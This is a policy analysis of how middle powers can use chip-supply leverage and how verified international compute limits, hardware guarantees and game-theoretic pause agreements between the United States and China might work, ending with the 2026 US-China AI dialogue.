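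Middle powers can obtain guaranteed access more easily if they have an alternative to the United States. Forethought therefore recommends that they build a relationship with China and be willing to sell it chips and equipment if Washington refuses them access. Suppose American access is worth 50 to a supplier, and switching to China would be worth 20 after American retaliation. Washington then has to offer at least 20 to keep the supplier. If retaliation would make switching worthless, Washington can keep the supplier by offering almost nothing.

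For most treaty allies, the figure is probably closer to zero. They depend on American forces, and China has too little compute to replace what they would lose. A supplier that carried out the threat would also strengthen the state its controls are meant to restrain. The argument is stronger for countries with no American alliance, and for software. Near-frontier Chinese models with open weights are cheap to obtain, and a country that has already downloaded one keeps it whatever Beijing does next.

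Middle powers could also pool their resources. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share the parts of AI that need scale, such as large training runs, but each keep control over how they use the results. It recommends that they focus on hospitals, railways, power grids and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the machine than about its price. Joint public purchasing would give suppliers a large market. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, similarly argues for small groups of countries with complementary skills. Liu's example is light-based chip components, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different piece.

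The obvious objection to pooling is its cost. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the EU's current tender for large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public funds. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Pooling also would not soon end American influence. Japan's Noetra, a consortium with 44 corporate and institutional investors that is building models for robotics, plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors. The United States could also respond to a joint effort with stricter chip licences, tariffs or pressure through security ties. Brookings recommends stockpiles and software that can move between suppliers, which would reduce the harm from a cutoff but not prevent one.

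A less confrontational option is to let others build the models and concentrate on using them. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting AI to government and industry is the one race in which middle powers can still lead. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) points out that a near-frontier model is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping. Späth adds that open models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months, so latecomers don't have to pay for the research.

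This is good advice for economic policy whatever else a government does, but it is much less helpful on security. Späth warns that leading companies are trying to stop others from copying their models, and if they succeed, the cheap alternatives may fall further behind. The Foundation for American Innovation's summary of Leicht and Ball's paper leaves open how a country could secure lasting access to imported AI. Being months behind would matter a great deal if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage in those months.

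*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* makes the most ambitious proposal, a treaty through which middle powers would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would control exports of AI hardware, limit imports of AI services from non-members, and impose penalties that rise from sanctions to complete economic isolation. They would impose each penalty together so that the target could not single out one member for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence against a dangerous project.

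The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This sensibly addresses the supplier's fear of going first, because nobody restricts anything until enough others have signed. The EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea together have roughly a quarter of world GDP but less than a tenth of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to reach the population threshold.

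The best argument for such a coalition is that it could work even if some states stayed out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a group controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter the states outside it. But that group would have to include the United States or work against it. Washington could offer each member a separate deal, and the coalition would unravel if one important supplier accepted. Even according to the proposal, a superpower close to superintelligence might accept total isolation for a chance of complete victory. The proposal's self-defence clause would then make matters worse, because middle powers would be threatening to attack a nuclear state over a danger that many lawyers would not call imminent.

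### How long the leverage will last

Suppliers lose leverage when their customers learn to do without them, and using the leverage speeds this up. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers, as Liu recounts. A threatened cutoff can have the same effect even if it never happens. If a cutoff would cost a customer four times as much as building factories that would prevent the loss, the customer will build them once it thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 25 percent.

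Taiwan's leverage over the United States may shrink before its leverage over China does. An industry forecast in the Taipei Times (2025) puts the US share of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres at almost 30 percent by 2032, and China's at 2 percent. The forecast assumes that companies carry out their plans, and President Trump has called the subsidies behind many of those plans a waste. If the forecast is roughly right, Washington will find Taiwan easier to replace in the early 2030s, while China will still need foreign factories or far more of its own. An ally's refusal to supply chips would then remain effective against China for longer than against the United States.

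Other suppliers have more time because new American factories will still need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and, for AI chips, mostly Korean memory. China is working on replacements for all of them, but its copy of an extreme ultraviolet machine was still unproven in mid-2026. The Gulf's offer of quick power and capital could lose its appeal much sooner if American developers find enough electricity at home.

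Rapid progress in AI could shorten all of these periods. A superpower whose AI could design machines and run factories would need foreign suppliers less. Forethought expects middle powers to lose bargaining strength the longer they wait, so they would do best to demand guarantees early. But Forethought admits that the boldest demands it proposes are still far outside normal politics. By the time voters and ministers accept that such guarantees are necessary, the superpowers may have little reason to grant them.

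## Verified limits on compute and the part outside states play in them

The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but a limit that binds both countries needs China's agreement and a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to it.

In the base example, a control that doubles only the rival's cost of arming cuts the subsidy needed for deterrence from 35 to 8. If a limit doubles both sides' costs, the required subsidy stays at 35 because the ratio between the two sides' willingness to fight doesn't change, but each side buys half as many arms. A rival might accept an equal limit because it makes the contest smaller without favouring either side.

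### Registers, inspections and chips that enforce rules

Most designs start with a record of who owns the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner, and having auditors check chips at random. The register could begin at the factory, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. The nuclear goods that governments control in a similar way have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A register would be much less effective for chips sold before it began, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken into China.

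Inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, so a company could accept the check without revealing its secrets.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping any training run that exceeds a fixed ceiling on computation, and mentions 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a possible ceiling. If Nvidia H200s run at 40 percent of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 10,000 of them would reach that ceiling in about two weeks, and 1,000 would take almost five months. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on clusters of thousands of chips. But better algorithms reduce the computation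 needed for a given level of ability, so regulators would have to keep lowering the ceiling. The paper suggests that an expert panel do this using broad capability tests.

The chips themselves could enforce some of these rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor, which could prove what the chip had done or block work that the agreement forbids. Each rival would worry that the other had hidden a way around the device, so the case could hold two such processors, one designed by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. A third country could then trust the device as long as it did not think the two rivals were colluding.

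Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they tested one in every 1,000 and a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one tampered device. If it had tampered with only 100, the chance would be less than 10 percent. Sampling is therefore useful against a large secret training cluster but not against the theft of a finished model, which may take only one compromised device.

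The rules would need regular updates. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which every major power must approve each update and chips lock when the current rules expire. Any major power could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to approve an update. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent this, but with only three approvers, two could threaten the third. Smaller states might share one seat as an approver, which would give them a veto over rules that bind both superpowers.

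Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to check national safeguards and a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import advanced chips. Access to chips would give countries a reason to accept inspection. This would probably attract the Gulf states and India, which need imports, but it is less persuasive for China, which has held up purchases of Nvidia's H200. Belfield also proposes moving the largest training runs into a project led by the United States and its allies, which would make it harder for China to see the inspectors as neutral.

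### When a rival would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition for a stable agreement. Let keeping it be worth 1 to each side, and let winning an AI race be worth *U*. Let *r* be the risk that a race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *q* the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if

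*U*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1.

The example sets *U* at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent, so the agreement holds if *q*, the violator's chance of winning, is below about 74 percent. If inspectors would find a violation within weeks, leaving the violator a 60 percent chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81. This is less than 1, so both sides keep the agreement. If detection takes a year and raises that chance to 85 percent, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.15, and each side wants to break it first.

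The result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win. If winning is worth 2, the agreement holds only when *q* is below 56 percent, so even a small head start could break it. A high enough risk of catastrophe would make detection unnecessary. When *U* is 1.5, that risk must be above one third for the condition to hold even if the violator is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*U*, or two thirds, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/*U*.

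The paper acknowledges that a government would probably rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.4 instead of 0, the highest safe value of *q* falls from 74 to 65 percent, so the agreement needs faster detection than the paper's example suggests.

Building limits into chips may make an agreement less stable than relying on inspections. With inspections alone, the victim of a violation still has unrestricted chips and can respond quickly, although the race that follows could be very dangerous. If the chips block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around the block gains a larger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

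A state that is far ahead may not want to join. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal agreement. The other side would have to offer a concession worth at least 0.08, and an outside state could help provide it.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

A detection system that is fast enough when an agreement begins may become too slow later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later in the pause takes less time to catch up with the leader.

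At the start, catching up would take 12 months. This is twice the follower's lag because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes. A secret program that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer. If inspectors catch the advance in time, the rival restarts its own program and the violator gets 1. A secret advance therefore gains nothing on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. This standard is low because 68 percent of secret advances would still succeed, and a cautious government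 might insist on a higher one.

The chance of catching a violation in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover it and *w* is the number of months available. As *w* shrinks, *m* has to rise to keep that chance the same. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
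|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

An open race has a payoff of 1, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, when a secret program needs less than 6.9 months to catch up. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. A one-month delay in restarting the victim's program would end the agreement earlier, at month 14.8, while a verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5.

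Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in the simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. With the much higher risks from the underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than answer a violation, and the follower knows this. The general point, that inspectors have less and less time as long as compute keeps growing, is more reliable than any of these dates.

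The main example also assumes a weaker follower than China would be against the United States. The follower's own research matches what it could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas China has roughly a seventh of America's. In Gan's model, research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so a seventh of the compute gives 38 percent of the capacity. Gan calculates that the agreement lasts until month 8.0 if the follower has 27 percent of the leader's capacity, but only until month 2.5 if it has 42 percent. National totals are a rough guide to what the leading laboratories can use, but they suggest that an American–Chinese pause would need better monitoring than the main example assumes.

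### Whether restraint is in a state's own interest

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ask when two countries would choose restraint in the first place. Each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of *c*. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

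(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 16. If *c* is 10, a country gets 60 when both hold back and 66 when it alone accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 20, a country gets only 56 by accelerating alone, so two countries that trust each other both hold back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it would then get 40 rather than the 24 it would get by holding back.

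Inspections help most in the second case, because they can reassure each country that the other is holding back. In the first case, a country would accelerate even if it knew its rival was holding back, so the agreement also needs a penalty of more than 6. Outside states could impose one by refusing to sell chips.

RAND's repeated version adds the returns that countries earn before general AI arrives. Suppose accelerating alone would again bring a net gain of 6 if general AI arrived now. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint must earn at least 6 more per round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as governments come to believe that general AI is close.

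*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives more reason to expect restraint. In its model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while one that pauses is slower but safe. *C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. For equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's equations imply that both countries race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

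The two models disagree about pausing alone. In RAND's model, a country never benefits from it, because a rival that accelerates endangers both countries anyway. In the moratorium model, the danger depends only on the winner's safety, so a country that pauses reduces the danger by keeping some chance of winning safely. RAND's assumption seems more realistic for rivals that are months apart, since the slower one could still build a dangerous system after losing. The moratorium paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the model. The case for pausing together is therefore stronger than for pausing alone.

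In the moratorium model, one-sided export controls may also have a drawback. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides race, with the other values unchanged. Once *C* exceeded about 1.4, the leader would pause even if the follower kept racing. The follower would match a pause only if *C* exceeded about 3.6, up from 1.6 when the two were equal. Controls that widen the American lead could therefore make a pause safer for the United States but less attractive to China.

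### What outside states can contribute

Outside states could pay for inspections, and those that expect to suffer in an AI war would have good reason to do so. At month 24 in Gan's example, monitoring costs each rival 0.30 more than it gains from the pause. Outside states could keep the agreement worthwhile by contributing 0.60 in total.

Outside states could also supply the inspectors. Japan and the Netherlands understand chipmaking, but Beijing might not trust them because they are American allies. Aarne and Petrie suggest posting one representative of each major bloc at every factory and having someone other than the manufacturer test the devices. Under this system, an outside state could run the testing laboratories, and neither rival would have to rely on that state's word alone.

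Hosting monitored data centres would give outside states more power, because a host could cut off a rival that broke the agreement. Suppose a follower has as much compute as the leader, is six months behind and learns nothing from the leader's work. By Gan's formula, it needs 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for an agreement to begin in the main example. If three quarters of its chips were abroad and the host switched them off at once, the follower would need about 8 months. An agreement could then begin, but growing compute would end it after about three months. Neither superpower seems likely to put so much of its compute in another country, and Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres show the risk to a host.

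Refusing to sell chips to a violator would work slowly, as export controls do. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving how fast it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Better security at the leader's laboratories may therefore delay the follower longer than a chip embargo would.

Chip suppliers could do more by limiting deliveries to both rivals while the agreement lasts. If compute stopped growing, a secret program would need as long to catch up in the agreement's second year as in its first. But TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would lose American orders as well as Chinese ones, so their governments would probably demand compensation.

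An outside state could also promise the weaker party chips or military help if the stronger one cheats. In the slow-detection example, a violator has an 85 percent chance of winning. If help for the victim reduced this to 70 percent, breaking the agreement would be worth about 0.95, and both sides would keep it.

The guarantee has to end if the weaker party itself cheats. Suppose an outside state would protect its ally after any failed race, making a loss worth 0.7 to the ally instead of 0. Even with fast detection and a 60 percent chance of winning, breaking the agreement would be worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 1.06. The ally would have a reason to cheat that it did not have without the guarantee.

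### How a limit could leave an ally unprotected

A successful limit might also make outside states less willing to defend their allies. If neither rival can gain a decisive lead in AI, an outside state has less reason to care which is ahead. The table applies this to the base example, using invented values rather than estimates for any real country.

| Situation | Outside state's stake | Prize's value to the ally | Prize's value to the rival | Subsidy that deters an attack | Subsidy the outside state sends | Ally's chance of keeping the prize |
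|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80 | 1 | 3 | 35 | 35 | 100% |
| Limit reduces only the outside state's stake | 10 | 1 | 3 | 35 | 0 | 17% |
| Limit also reduces the prize's value to the rival | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Limit reduces the prize's value to everyone | 10 | 1/3 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 17% |

In the second row, the rival values the prize as much as before, but the outside state is no longer willing to commit 35 to protect it, so the rival attacks. In the third row, the rival values the prize so much less that deterrence requires only 3, which the outside state commits. When the outside state's stake is 10, it protects its ally only if the rival values the prize at about 1.1 or less.

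The last row shows that making the prize less valuable to everyone is not enough. The ally also becomes less willing to fight, so deterrence still takes 35. The war would be smaller, but the ally would lose as often as in the second row.

Taiwan could end up in the position shown in the second row. A compute limit might make Taiwanese chip factories less important to Washington, but Beijing's claim to the island does not depend on them. If the United States negotiated such a limit, it would have to justify defending Taiwan on grounds other than the race for AI.

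### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both versions, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither quoted passage mentions a limit on compute.

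The difference in names is probably minor. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The missing details about the incident channel matter more. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

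Berkowitz (2026) also reported, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the next exchange was due by November. As of December 2026, the September agreement is the only result of the dialogue that can be confirmed, and the outcome of that exchange remains uncertain.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected incident reports rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for a report was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

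Belfield's chip agreement, the global ceiling on training runs and the hardware guarantees are all proposals. Some of the parts exist, including Nvidia's location-tracking software and commercial security processors, but Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial security designs are often too weak for rivals to rely on. An incident channel could help the two governments practise sharing information about AI, but it relies on voluntary reports, and a compute limit needs inspections that work even when a government is trying to hide a problem.
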